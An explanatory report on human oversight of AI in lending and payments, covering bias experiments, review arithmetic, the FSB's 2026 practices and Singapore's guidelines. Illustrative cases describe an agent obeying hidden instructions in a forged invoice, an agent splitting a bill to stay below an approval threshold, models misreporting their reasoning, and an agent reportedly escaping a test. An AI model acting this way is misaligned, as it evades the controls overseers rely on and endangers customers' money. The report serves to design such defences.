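Most safeguards on automated decisions depend on a person noticing when the machine is wrong. Reviewers may accept wrong recommendations (automation bias) or reject correct ones because they are reluctant to take a machine's advice (algorithm aversion). A large European experiment with bankers and recruiters found more aversion than automation bias, but a biased system still influenced the reviewers' decisions.

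### Bankers and recruiters with fair and biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran in Italy and Germany in 2023. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play applicants for jobs and loans. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of how well they would do a job. Each also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

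The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" models predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Then 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many plus or minus marks each applicant received for gender and nationality. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

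Participants followed the AI's advice only weakly. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

Participants rejected much of the advice, but it still changed whom they chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With a fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With a generic model, they favoured men. Despite the warning, they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. A bank therefore cannot assume that reviewers who often override a system are correcting its bias.

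They also had a financial reason to accept it. The researchers estimated that in lending, the generic model, which discriminated, was about 92% accurate and the fair one about 85%, so a participant paid on results could expect to earn more with the generic model. Bank staff may face the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

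The experiment involved a few euros and 12 choices in one session. A loan officer who reviews hundreds of cases a week might become more complacent, or more skilled. Participants also chose between two applicants, whereas a reviewer approves or rejects a machine's decision on one. The results are therefore better evidence that biased advice influences professionals than of how many wrong decisions a loan officer would miss.

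### Whether oversight rules can make matters worse

Many laws nevertheless rely on human review, including the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that such requirements can legitimise flawed systems. If people cannot oversee an algorithm well, requiring them to do so gives a false sense of security. Government agencies adopt algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and they and their suppliers can shirk accountability when the algorithms cause harm.

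Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. A private bank has no equivalent of this democratic approval, but it could easily adopt the requirement for evidence by testing a lending model and its reviewers together on past applications before approving the model.

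Defenders of human oversight reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links oversight to preventing discrimination but also treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. On that view, a refused borrower benefits from explaining an unusual situation to a person even if the refusal stands. The German research institute HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in lending, especially in ambiguous cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) says human judgement should be built in at several stages, including system design. This answers part of Green's objection, because people can then prevent a flaw instead of having to spot its effects.

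These are good reasons to give people a role, but they are not evidence that a reviewer's approval catches errors. Managers could ask whether they would still approve a system if its reviewers caught only half of its mistakes. If they would not, they are relying on the reviewers and need to know how well those reviewers perform.

### Human and automated lending compared

The best evidence that human underwriters can do worse than software comes from car loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced an automated system in 2013 but kept its human underwriters. The lender assigned each application at random to the software or to a person. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans, according to a 2021 presentation of the study by Jansen and colleagues.

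The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. That is a difference of 1.6 percentage points, which implies a default rate of about 22% rather than 23.5%. The software also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, so at least some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more. People and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse than the software on complex and risky ones.

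The lender's rules help to explain why. High-risk borrowers needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate if their loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Car dealers typically send an application to several lenders, so an underwriter who wants to win the business has a reason to keep a risky loan just under the limit. The human underwriters approved more loans just under the limit, to riskier borrowers and at lower interest rates. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than comparable loans approved by humans. Like Citigroup's soft blocks, the limit did little to restrain people who had a reason to get past it.

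The experiment compared people with software that replaced them and did not test people who check software. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Costello and co-authors that is closer to that arrangement, and it found that human discretion slightly improved on a machine's recommendations. The two results are compatible because an underwriter may be worse than a model at judging a whole application but still know something useful that the model does not.

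Human discretion can also add bias. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studies the Paycheck Protection Program, in which private lenders made more than $800 billion of loans to small US firms during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government fully guaranteed the loans and fixed their terms, so lenders had no credit risk to consider. But they received far more applications than they could process and had to choose which to handle first.

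The online marketplace Lendio sent about 280,000 completed applications almost at random to banks and to more automated lenders. Black-owned firms were as likely as others to receive a loan from the automated lenders, but 3.9 percentage points less likely to receive one from the banks. When a group of small banks automated their processing, the share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points from 4.4%. Part of the rise came from the banks making smaller loans and lending in new areas, but 4.3 points remained after Howell and colleagues controlled for such differences.

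These lenders mostly automated tasks such as checking payrolls, not the judgement of who would repay. The study therefore does not show that a credit-scoring model would be fair, and Earnest's college variable shows how one might be unfair. One co-author works for Ocrolus, which analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. The comparison within the same banks is still strong evidence that removing human discretion from a process can reduce discrimination.

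### When human judgement was worth having

The pandemic also gave human underwriters an advantage. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares car loans approved automatically with those approved by people at Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies between 2018 and 2022. Both companies automated many more decisions for applicants above certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their default rates is probably due to whether a person or an automated system approved the loan.

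Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated loans and those reviewed by people before the pandemic. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three. The three-year figure may exaggerate the effect on a typical portfolio. Crossing a threshold raised the chance of automated approval by only about 8.5 percentage points, so the calculation magnifies a small difference. It also covers only borrowers near the thresholds. In a broader comparison, three-year default rates rose by 2.6 points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used people.

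After the pandemic began, human underwriters made car loans that were shorter, and smaller relative to the car's value, than those the automated systems made. Khoei suggests the underwriters recognised that government support had temporarily inflated credit scores and that some industries were about to lay off workers. The models were trained on data from normal years and couldn't adjust without new repayment data. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders had updated the models.

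Lenders that used both automated and human underwriting moved some applications to people, but the automated share fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Existing underwriters had little spare time, and new ones take a long time to train. A bank that hopes to fall back on human judgement in a crisis therefore has to keep enough experienced underwriters in normal times, when they may seem unnecessary.

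### How review can add more mistakes than it removes

Even careful reviewers can make a good system worse. If $e$ is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, $c$ is the share of those that reviewers correct and $f$ is the share of right decisions that they wrongly overturn, the error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Suppose a bank's system makes 20,000 decisions a day and 1% are wrong. Reviewers fix 60% of the 200 errors, which leaves 80. If they also overturn 1% of the 19,800 correct decisions, they add 198 new errors, and the total rises from 200 to 278. To reduce the total, they would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6% of the correct decisions.

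If 10% of the system's decisions were wrong, the same reviewers would cut the number of errors from 2,000 to 980. Review is therefore most useful when a model performs badly, as many did early in the pandemic. Reviewers need to be more cautious about overriding a model that performs well.

Errors are rarely equally harmful, but a simple count gives them equal weight. A bank might accept ten extra delays to genuine payments to stop one large fraudulent transfer. In that case, it should weight each kind of error by the harm it causes before deciding whether review is worthwhile.

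### Reviewing 20,000 decisions a day

Time is a further problem. Reviewing 20,000 decisions for three minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight hours without a break. Three minutes is enough to compare a few figures but probably not to read a small firm's accounts. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green made a similar point in the Financial Times, saying that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

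Human review can also cost more than the technology. In a letter published in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's AI customer-service agent. Human oversight accounted for 70–75% of the agent's variable running costs, and use of the AI model for 20–25%. A bank under pressure to cut costs may give each reviewer more cases, which makes approval without checking more likely.

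The obvious alternative is to review a random sample. If a share $p$ of decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one error is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A random sample of 200 decisions has an 87% chance of including at least one error if 1% of decisions are wrong, but only an 18% chance if 0.1% are. A reviewer must also recognise the error. If reviewers notice a share $c$ of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one is $1-(1-pc)^n$, where $p$ is the share of decisions that are wrong and $n$ is the number reviewed. The table assumes that $c$ is 60% and that each review takes three minutes.

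| Decisions sampled | Hours of review | Includes an error if 1% are wrong | Reviewer finds one | Includes an error if 0.1% are wrong | Reviewer finds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 87% | 70% | 18% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 50 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 63% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 150 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% | 83% |

If a bank's system makes 20,000 decisions a day, an error rate of 0.1% means 20 wrong decisions a day. A bank that samples 200 of these decisions every day would have a 91% chance of finding at least one error within 20 working days. By the end of that period, the system would have made about 400 wrong decisions, and the bank would still have to find the rest.

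Reviewing a sample of decisions helps a bank monitor a system, but it does not approve the decisions that nobody reviewed. It is useful mainly because one error can lead staff to the cause of many. At Wells Fargo, recalculating one refusal might have led staff to the cause of the others.

Banks are more likely to catch errors if they sample where errors are most likely. Suppose half of the 20 daily errors occur among the 1,000 applicants closest to the cut-off. The error rate in that group is 1%, so a sample of 200 from it has at least an 87% chance of including an error. Staff should still sample some other decisions at random, because they cannot always predict where a system will go wrong.

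### What makes review effective

A bank may still want a person to approve a few important decisions individually. The Financial Stability Board considers oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

Reviewers need information as well as skill to catch errors. A credit officer who sees only an AI system's summary of a bakery's accounts cannot tell that the system copied the wrong profit figure. The officer needs the original accounts and enough time to read them. Reviewers also need to know what the system leaves out. If a borrower's largest customer has just closed, a reviewer may have good reason to override a score based on last year's sales. Asking reviewers to record the fact that justified an override would help the bank distinguish such overrides from those based only on preference.

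Authority means that a reviewer can stop a decision without first persuading the team that benefits from it. In the European experiment, participants asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. A bank could give its reviewers written rules, such as a requirement to stop any application with conflicting income figures, and protect them from criticism for the delay.

Incentives may be the hardest part of human review to get right. If a bank pays reviewers by the number of cases they finish, careful reviewers earn less. Competition for business can also distort judgement, as the case of the car-loan underwriters shows. The Financial Stability Board suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight, but a bank can use them only if it knows which decisions were right.

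Approval by a person often does not catch errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias occurred, partly because people may disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been. Override rates alone are not sufficient proof, because a careless reviewer can override as many decisions as a careful one.

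Hsu and colleagues suggest giving reviewers test cases that are deliberately wrong. These avoid the problem because the bank knows the right answer. The bank should also include correct decisions that look unusual, to measure how often reviewers overturn them. Together, the two kinds of case give estimates of $c$ and $f$ in the formula for errors after review.

A few planted cases are not enough to judge an individual reviewer. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. For a team that catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53–67%. The cases also have to resemble real errors, or staff will learn to recognise the tests and check less carefully the rest of the time.

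To test for discrimination, a bank could plant pairs of applications that differ only in, for example, the applicant's nationality, and send the two applications in each pair to different reviewers. A consistent gap across many pairs would be strong evidence of bias, though no single decision would prove it. The bank should then show reviewers the results. Participants in the European experiment complained that they received no feedback, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

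### Using AI to check AI

Banks can also have a second AI system check every decision and send the doubtful ones to people. In the example of 20,000 decisions with 200 errors, suppose the second system flags 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions. Reviewers would receive 576 cases a day, which four people could handle, compared with the 125 needed to review every decision. But only 180 of those cases would be errors, so the reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms and might start to dismiss the system's warnings, as Citigroup's traders did with theirs.

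The arrangement is much weaker if both systems share a model or data. Suppose half of the 200 errors come from misreading the accounts of seasonal businesses, and the second system uses the same model and misreads them in the same way. It would miss all 100 of those errors and 10 of the others. Missed errors would rise from 20 to 110 a day, while alerts would fall from 576 to 486. A manager might think the lending system had improved because there were fewer alerts.

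Certavixx Technologies, which promotes its own approach to AI assurance, argued in its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation that a monitoring system needs to be structurally independent of what it monitors, with separate accountability and no shared incentives. Buying the two systems from different vendors may not make them independent, because both could run on the same underlying model.

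The Financial Stability Board's draft similarly says that comparing a model's results with another's is most helpful when the other model uses different data or methods. Some errors are best checked without AI. A short conventional program can recalculate a borrower's monthly payment, and a comparison with tax records can expose a misread income. People should also review a sample of the decisions on which both AI systems agree, because a mistake they share will not trigger an alert.

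## The Financial Stability Board's sound practices of October 2026

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) guidance on AI is mostly about choices that managers make long before anyone reviews a case. These choices determine whether reviewers have enough time and whether a second AI system is truly independent of the first. The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and released the final text on 15 October. It is sending the text to the G20 group of large economies, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* (2026).

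The guidance consists of 12 voluntary practices. The Financial Stability Board's decisions have no legal force, and in its June draft it described the practices as a "menu" rather than an international standard. It still "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them, and warned that following them does not excuse a bank from complying with local law.

The practices may still carry weight with supervisors, as Skadden expects in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Some of the people responsible for them are bank supervisors. Ho Hern Shin, who led the work, is a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, according to the Board's press release on the draft (FSB, 2026). Michelle Bowman, who chairs the committee responsible, is in charge of bank supervision at the US Federal Reserve.

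### What the board and managers should do

Four of the practices concern the whole organisation. Under the first, the board of directors considers AI when it sets the bank's risk appetite. The June draft suggests that the board could ban some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. A ban is easier to enforce than a general statement about caution because a programmer can build it into a system's permissions.

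The board also needs reports that show whether its approach is working. The draft mentions risk reports, failures, audit findings, hours saved and the number of staff using AI tools. The last two alone would not show the board whether agents stay within their limits. The board should also revisit its decisions not to use AI. According to PYMNTS, the final text counts weaker defences against cyberattacks among the risks of not adopting AI, so a board cannot assume that rejecting all uses of AI is safe.

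The second practice covers accountability. A bank can run its AI governance centrally, leave it to business units or combine the two. One very large bank in the draft's case studies found that scattered development no longer worked and set up a central AI group under the chief executive. The group speeds up the use of AI and makes sure that business lines apply risk and compliance standards consistently. Those two jobs conflict, much as they did at JPMorgan, where the traders' division produced the model that measured their risk. The draft's separate requirement that testers be independent of developers matters most in a bank organised this way.

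Under the third practice, banks add AI to their existing risk framework and write new policies only where the old ones leave gaps. They can approve AI in stages, from a supervised experiment to a pilot to full use. They keep an inventory of their AI uses that records details such as what is approved, what is prohibited, who is accountable and which other systems each use depends on. Some banks also record the tools each agent can access and its guardrails. A few "certify" an agent for use within fixed boundaries and then reuse it in several places, which saves work but can spread a fault across them.

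### Materiality and risk are different things

The Board asks banks to assess the materiality and risk of each use of AI before they start it and again later. Materiality is how important the use is to the bank's survival, critical operations and main legal duties. Risk is the harm the system could do to the bank or its customers. In the June draft's example, an agent performs a minor task, so the bank could manage without it, but it could do serious damage because it has access to a large amount of sensitive data.

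How a bank combines the two assessments therefore matters. If it scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, the minor agent with dangerous access scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a system of medium importance and medium risk scores 3 × 3 = 9 and gets more attention. Using the higher of the two scores instead would avoid this. The draft contains no formula, only a recommendation that banks capture every relevant dimension systematically.

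Banks assess risk both before controls (inherent risk) and after them (residual risk). They reassess it at regular intervals and after events such as an incident or a decision to extend a system to critical operations. Such an extension is easy to miss because banks often try AI on something unimportant and expand its use as they gain confidence. A system can therefore reach a critical function with only the approval given for a much smaller one.

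### Human oversight and the controls on agents

Under the tenth practice, human oversight should fit the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The draft recommends that the people who monitor a system after deployment be different from those who designed it, and that the bank document who is responsible at each stage. Staff should also track when people override the system and use the pattern to improve the system and its oversight.

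Customers can also take part in oversight by appealing against decisions such as a refused loan. Appeals can reveal errors that reviewers miss, because applicants know their own circumstances. Appeals might have helped the borrowers whom Wells Fargo wrongly refused, if those borrowers had known that something was wrong. But customers only appeal against decisions they dislike, so appeals don't reveal loans that the bank should not have made.

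The Financial Stability Board's draft adds more specific controls for agents. Each agent gets its own identifier, so that records show which agent did what and the bank can withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others. Agents and any sub-agents they create receive only the permissions their task requires. The bank defines which actions are prohibited and which need a person's approval, including high-risk actions and steps outside the scope people originally set. It also limits an agent's connections to data, systems and other agents until it is confident the agent can use them safely.

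The draft is strictest about money, especially customers' money. It suggests that a person, or two people separately, should approve transactions above a value set by the bank. It also suggests restricting an agent's access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment, and keeping an audit trail of everything the agent does with money.

Records should cover the agent's intermediate steps as well as the result. The draft mentions the agent's reasoning for each decision, the data and tools it used, and how it evaluated its own success. That evaluation can reveal that the agent misinterpreted its goal, for example if it reports success at the wrong task.

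An agent's record of its reasoning is less reliable evidence than a log of the files it opened and the commands it sent, kept by the systems that received them. In an example about an insurer, the draft refers to research in which language models described one set of steps while apparently following another. Ramasamy S, an individual who responded to the consultation, drew the same distinction and asked for records that let a bank reconstruct an agent's behaviour without relying on the agent's own account.

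The draft would have banks investigate both reviewers who approve everything and those who override an agent so often that the agent seems to be pursuing the wrong goal. It also asks banks to decide in advance which results would move an agent from one form of oversight to another. For example, if an agent's error rate rises above a set limit, the bank could stop it from acting alone until staff have found the cause.

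Institutions and individuals remain accountable under the draft, even where AI does most of the monitoring. Some securities regulators are trying out AI systems that assess other AI systems, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

### What respondents wanted changed

Banks and their trade associations broadly supported the draft, largely because it prescribed little. GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals* reports that the American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance supported its non-prescriptive approach and suggested changes to definitions, case studies and individual practices. JPMorganChase called itself "strongly aligned" with the Board. GFMA, a global association of capital-markets firms, welcomed the freedom to adapt existing processes and asked for coordination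 between standard-setters so that firms do not face conflicting rules in different countries.

Regulators also cared about proportionality. The headline on a report by Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, sums up her position in a July speech as a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk AI. The draft already let smaller banks, and banks using AI where little is at stake, apply only the relevant practices or adapt them. However, each bank classifies the risk of its own uses, and a bank in a hurry has a reason to classify them as low-risk.

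Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to the voluntary approach. It argued that firms that profit from moving fast would choose which practices to adopt, so the practices might only endorse what those firms were already doing. This objection is strong because Citigroup and Earnest did not follow even their own approval rules, and voluntary practices from an international body would have been at least as easy to ignore. The best reply is that supervisors can use the practices to ask firms better questions, but that depends on whether each country's supervisors do so.

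Several individuals wanted controls that an examiner could test. Stephen T proposed that banks set a maximum time for fully deactivating a high-risk agent after deciding to switch it off, and then test whether they can meet that limit. Devin asked for evidence about each important decision that relies on AI, including credit and capital allocation decisions, but not for everyday office use.

Ramasamy S's response addressed human review that is only a formality. Ramasamy S asked banks to place review at points in an agent's work where a person can realistically do it and where it has a real effect. An approval box at the end of a forty-step task may meet neither condition, because the reviewer cannot retrace the steps and the agent may already have emailed the customer.

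### What the final text changed

The Board kept the 12 practices and strengthened its advice on agents. According to CNA, its reasons were the feedback on the draft, growing interest in agents among financial institutions, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. CNA's report, from Reuters, also mentions the July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but as background to policymakers' concern rather than as one of the Board's reasons.

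| Subject | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight should fit the risk | More intensive oversight is "critical" |
| Approval by a person | At "appropriate checkpoints" | Clear triggers based on risk |
| Prohibited actions | The bank defines them | They may include any action beyond the bank's risk appetite |
| Connections | Limited until the bank is confident the agent is safe | Isolated settings for training and use, or limits where isolation is impossible |
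| Agents as staff | Treat them as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that they do not reason like people |

The change from checkpoints to triggers is an improvement. A checkpoint sits at one point in a process, so an agent that takes another route may never reach it. Software can test for a trigger, such as a new recipient, whichever route the agent takes. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that banks should define, based on the risks of each application, the specific conditions that make approval compulsory.

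ABC Color reports that the practices link an agent's prohibited actions to the bank's risk appetite, so the agent's limits follow from a decision by the board. An agent can't directly test whether a payment exceeds the bank's risk appetite, so risk staff must first translate the board's decision into amounts that software can check, such as a $10,000 payment limit.

The draft advised banks to extend their human resources controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The final text drops this and warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

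The comparison with staff had some practical appeal because managers already know that an employee needs a supervisor, limited access to systems and a procedure for leaving, and an agent needs all three. But other staff controls rest on assumptions about people. A bank gives a new clerk small tasks first because someone who handles them sensibly will probably do the same with larger ones. The clerk also understands unwritten rules and has a job to lose. These assumptions don't hold reliably for an agent, whose behaviour can change with a new prompt.

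The text remains a set of recommendations, so the industry mostly kept the flexibility it wanted. Better Markets got firmer wording on agents but no obligation. The changes that CNA, InfoCom and ABC Color describe do not include the time limit for switching agents off that Stephen T wanted or the evidence for each decision that Devin wanted.

### The controls applied to a payment agent

Suppose the invented bank pays suppliers' invoices on behalf of its business customers and gives the work to an agent. The agent reads each invoice, matches it with the customer's order and prepares the payment. On a normal day it prepares 1,000 payments. Of these, 900 are for $10,000 or less, 90 are for between $10,000 and $100,000, and 10 are for more than $100,000.

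The service is not essential to the bank's survival, so its materiality is modest. Its risk is high because the agent handles customers' money and a completed payment is hard to reverse. The most cautious course would be to follow an example in the June draft, where an institution bars its new agent from all financial transactions until it has tested the agent further. The bank could run the agent on last month's invoices in an isolated copy of its systems, where no payment can leave. Once in service, the agent needs new invoices every day, so the bank can no longer isolate it completely and limits the agent's connections instead.

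| Control | What the bank decides |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The agent has its own login, which no person or other agent uses |
| Prohibited actions | Changing a supplier's bank details, or its own limits and records |
| Access to payments | The agent puts payments in a queue and cannot send them |
| Up to $10,000 | A conventional program checks each payment, and an employee releases them in batches |
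| $10,000 to $100,000 | One employee approves each payment |
| Above $100,000 | Two employees approve each payment separately |
| Daily total | The program stops payments of up to $10,000 once they reach $2.5 million |
| Records | The bank's systems log every file the agent opens and every action it attempts |

A criminal sends the bakery a forged invoice for a $48,000 oven. The invoice gives a new account number and contains hidden text instructing the agent to update the supplier's bank details. The agent tries to do so but lacks permission. The checking program then blocks the payment because the account is not on file, and an employee phones the supplier on the old number. The log records the agent's attempt, so staff know to look for other invoices with the same hidden text.

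Suppose instead that the invoice is genuine, but the employee who should approve it is at lunch. The agent's instructions are to pay every invoice by five o'clock, so it splits the bill into five payments of $9,600, each below the $10,000 that triggers individual approval. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it has broken no written rule, but a clerk would know that splitting the bill was a way around the limit. This is the kind of unexpected interpretation that the Board had in mind. The remedy is for the checking program to apply the $10,000 trigger to the total paid against each invoice.

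The trigger also has to fit the number of reviewers. If an ordinary approval takes 5 minutes, and each of the two people who approve a large payment needs 15, the work comes to

$$90 \times 5 + 10 \times 2 \times 15 = 750 \text{ minutes}$$

or 12.5 hours a day, which two people can manage. Lowering the first trigger to $1,000 looks safer. But if 400 of the smaller payments are above that amount, the work rises to almost 46 hours and requires six people. If the bank keeps only two, they have less than a minute and a half for each ordinary approval. They would probably start approving payments without checking them, including the $90,000 ones that they used to examine properly.

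The employee who releases the small payments cannot check 900 of them either. They can look at the total, the number of payments and anything the program has flagged, so the bank relies mainly on the program and the daily cap. The bank should base the cap on its risk appetite. If the board accepts a loss of at most $1 million from one day's faulty payments, a cap of $2.5 million is too high unless the bank can count on recovering 60% of the money.

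The queue also makes it easier to stop the agent. Over an eight-hour day, the agent prepares about two payments a minute. If staff take half an hour to withdraw its access, it adds about 60 more payments to the queue, and an employee can delete them. An agent with direct access to the payment system would already have sent them.

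## Singapore and India: rules written with AI agents in mind

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, went beyond the Financial Stability Board's voluntary practices on 7 October 2026 by issuing AI guidelines that it expects every financial institution it supervises to meet. It had already helped publish an industry proposal for checking each of an AI agent's actions before it takes effect. The Reserve Bank of India has drafted guidance that relies mostly on approving a system in advance.

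### What Singapore expects

MAS proposed its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 13 November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The final version covers all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027. Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from that date and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

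The first stage covers the duties of the board and senior management, and the systems a bank uses to find its AI and assess the risks. The second stage covers human oversight, testing and the control of third-party AI, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. This order makes sense because a bank cannot supervise a system it doesn't know it has. But banks have two years from the publication of the guidelines before they should meet the section on human oversight, and they may give agents much more authority in that time.

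The board and senior managers should set policies, lines of accountability and a clear risk appetite for AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that they should review the policies regularly and give staff a way to report incidents.

Each institution should also keep an inventory of its AI uses. The final guidelines mention the approved uses of each system, its training data and the people accountable for it. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, the draft's list was longer and included each system's dependencies and whether anyone had validated it. For an agent, the approved uses may be the most useful entry. If an agent is listed as approved only for drafting credit proposals and the bank's logs show it changing credit limits, an auditor can see that it has gone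 beyond its approved use.

The bank then assesses what MAS calls risk materiality. The Financial Stability Board rates a system's importance and its risk separately, but MAS's draft combined three dimensions in one assessment:

- Impact is the harm that a failure could do to the bank, its customers or others.
- Complexity covers how difficult the system is to understand and predict.
- Reliance is how far the bank depends on the system's output, including how much it lets the system do alone.

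The Straits Times reports that, under MAS's final guidelines, institutions should consider the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy they have given the AI. A model that recommends credit limits and an agent that changes them could contain the same software, but the agent would get a higher risk rating because nobody checks its changes before they affect customers. In any case, MAS expects stricter controls for AI that makes credit decisions.

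MAS describes all this as "supervisory expectations". In general, a bank that doesn't follow a MAS guideline commits no offence and pays no fine for that alone, but MAS can count the failure against the bank when assessing its risk. The guidelines have less force than a law, but more than the international practices, because MAS both wrote them and inspects the banks.

### What changed from the draft

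Most of the reported changes make the guidelines easier to follow. The draft gave institutions 12 months to comply, and the final version gives them 24 for the most demanding sections. The draft also proposed that institutions with material exposure to AI risk have a dedicated oversight group with members from several departments. MAS now accepts existing committees if they oversee AI adequately. This avoids creating committees that add no real oversight, but a bank should check that at least one member of its existing committee understands what an agent's permissions allow it to do.

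In reply to respondents, MAS said that a basic policy, such as a ban on entering clients' confidential information, is enough where poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm. The Straits Times gives proofreading emails and summarising internal meetings as examples. The test depends on how a tool is used, so the same chatbot needs only basic rules when a credit officer uses it to tidy up an email, but much more control when the officer uses it to summarise a bakery's accounts for a loan decision.

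The guidelines leave one large subject open. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs on agents.

Meanwhile, banks can use a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital-markets firms and other organisations developed it under Project MindForge, which MAS launched in 2023 to improve AI risk management. The toolkit includes a handbook with case studies and covers agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). The toolkit appeared more than six months before the final guidelines, so a bank that based its controls on it should check them against the final text.

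### Checking an agent's action before it takes effect

An agent that a bank has listed, assessed and approved can still later do something nobody foresaw. On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial institutions and technology firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper on how to catch such actions. Runtime is when a program is in use, rather than being built or tested.

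The white paper starts from the fact that agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene. According to Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, it proposes checkpoints for the agent's behaviour. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* says the paper covers how to authorise an agent's actions, when to bring in a person, and what to record about each decision. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* calls this a shift from static oversight of models to control at the point where a system acts. Pre-trade limits, which trading firms have long used, are a simple form of such control.

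SAFR is a proposal. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what MAS will require in future. A bank in Singapore can meet the October guidelines without using SAFR.

### One credit limit, step by step

Suppose the invented bank uses an agent to handle customers' requests for higher credit card limits. A warehouse manager with a limit of $4,000 asks for $7,000. Under the framework, each institution defines its own mandates and limits, so the figures below are only illustrative.

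The bank has authorised the agent through a written mandate that software can check. The agent may raise a customer's limit by up to $5,000 in any 12 months if the customer has missed no payments in the past year and the bank has verified the customer's income in the past six months. Its increases across all customers may total no more than $4 million a month.

The agent reads the manager's file and proposes an increase of $3,000. It cannot change the limit itself, so it sends the proposal to a checkpoint, a separate program that it cannot alter. The checkpoint confirms which agent sent the proposal and that the agent may raise credit limits. It then looks up the customer's payments and income in the bank's own records rather than relying on the agent's summary, which could be wrong if the agent misread the income. If the records are unavailable, the checkpoint should refuse the proposal,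 unlike Citigroup's order screen, which filled in a price of −1 and carried on.

The proposal is within the mandate, but it meets the bank's $2,500 trigger for approval, so the checkpoint passes it to a credit officer. The officer sees that the last payment from the manager's employer was redundancy pay. The proposal had passed every automatic check because the bank verified the manager's income three months ago, when the manager still had the job. The officer refuses the increase until the manager has a new income.

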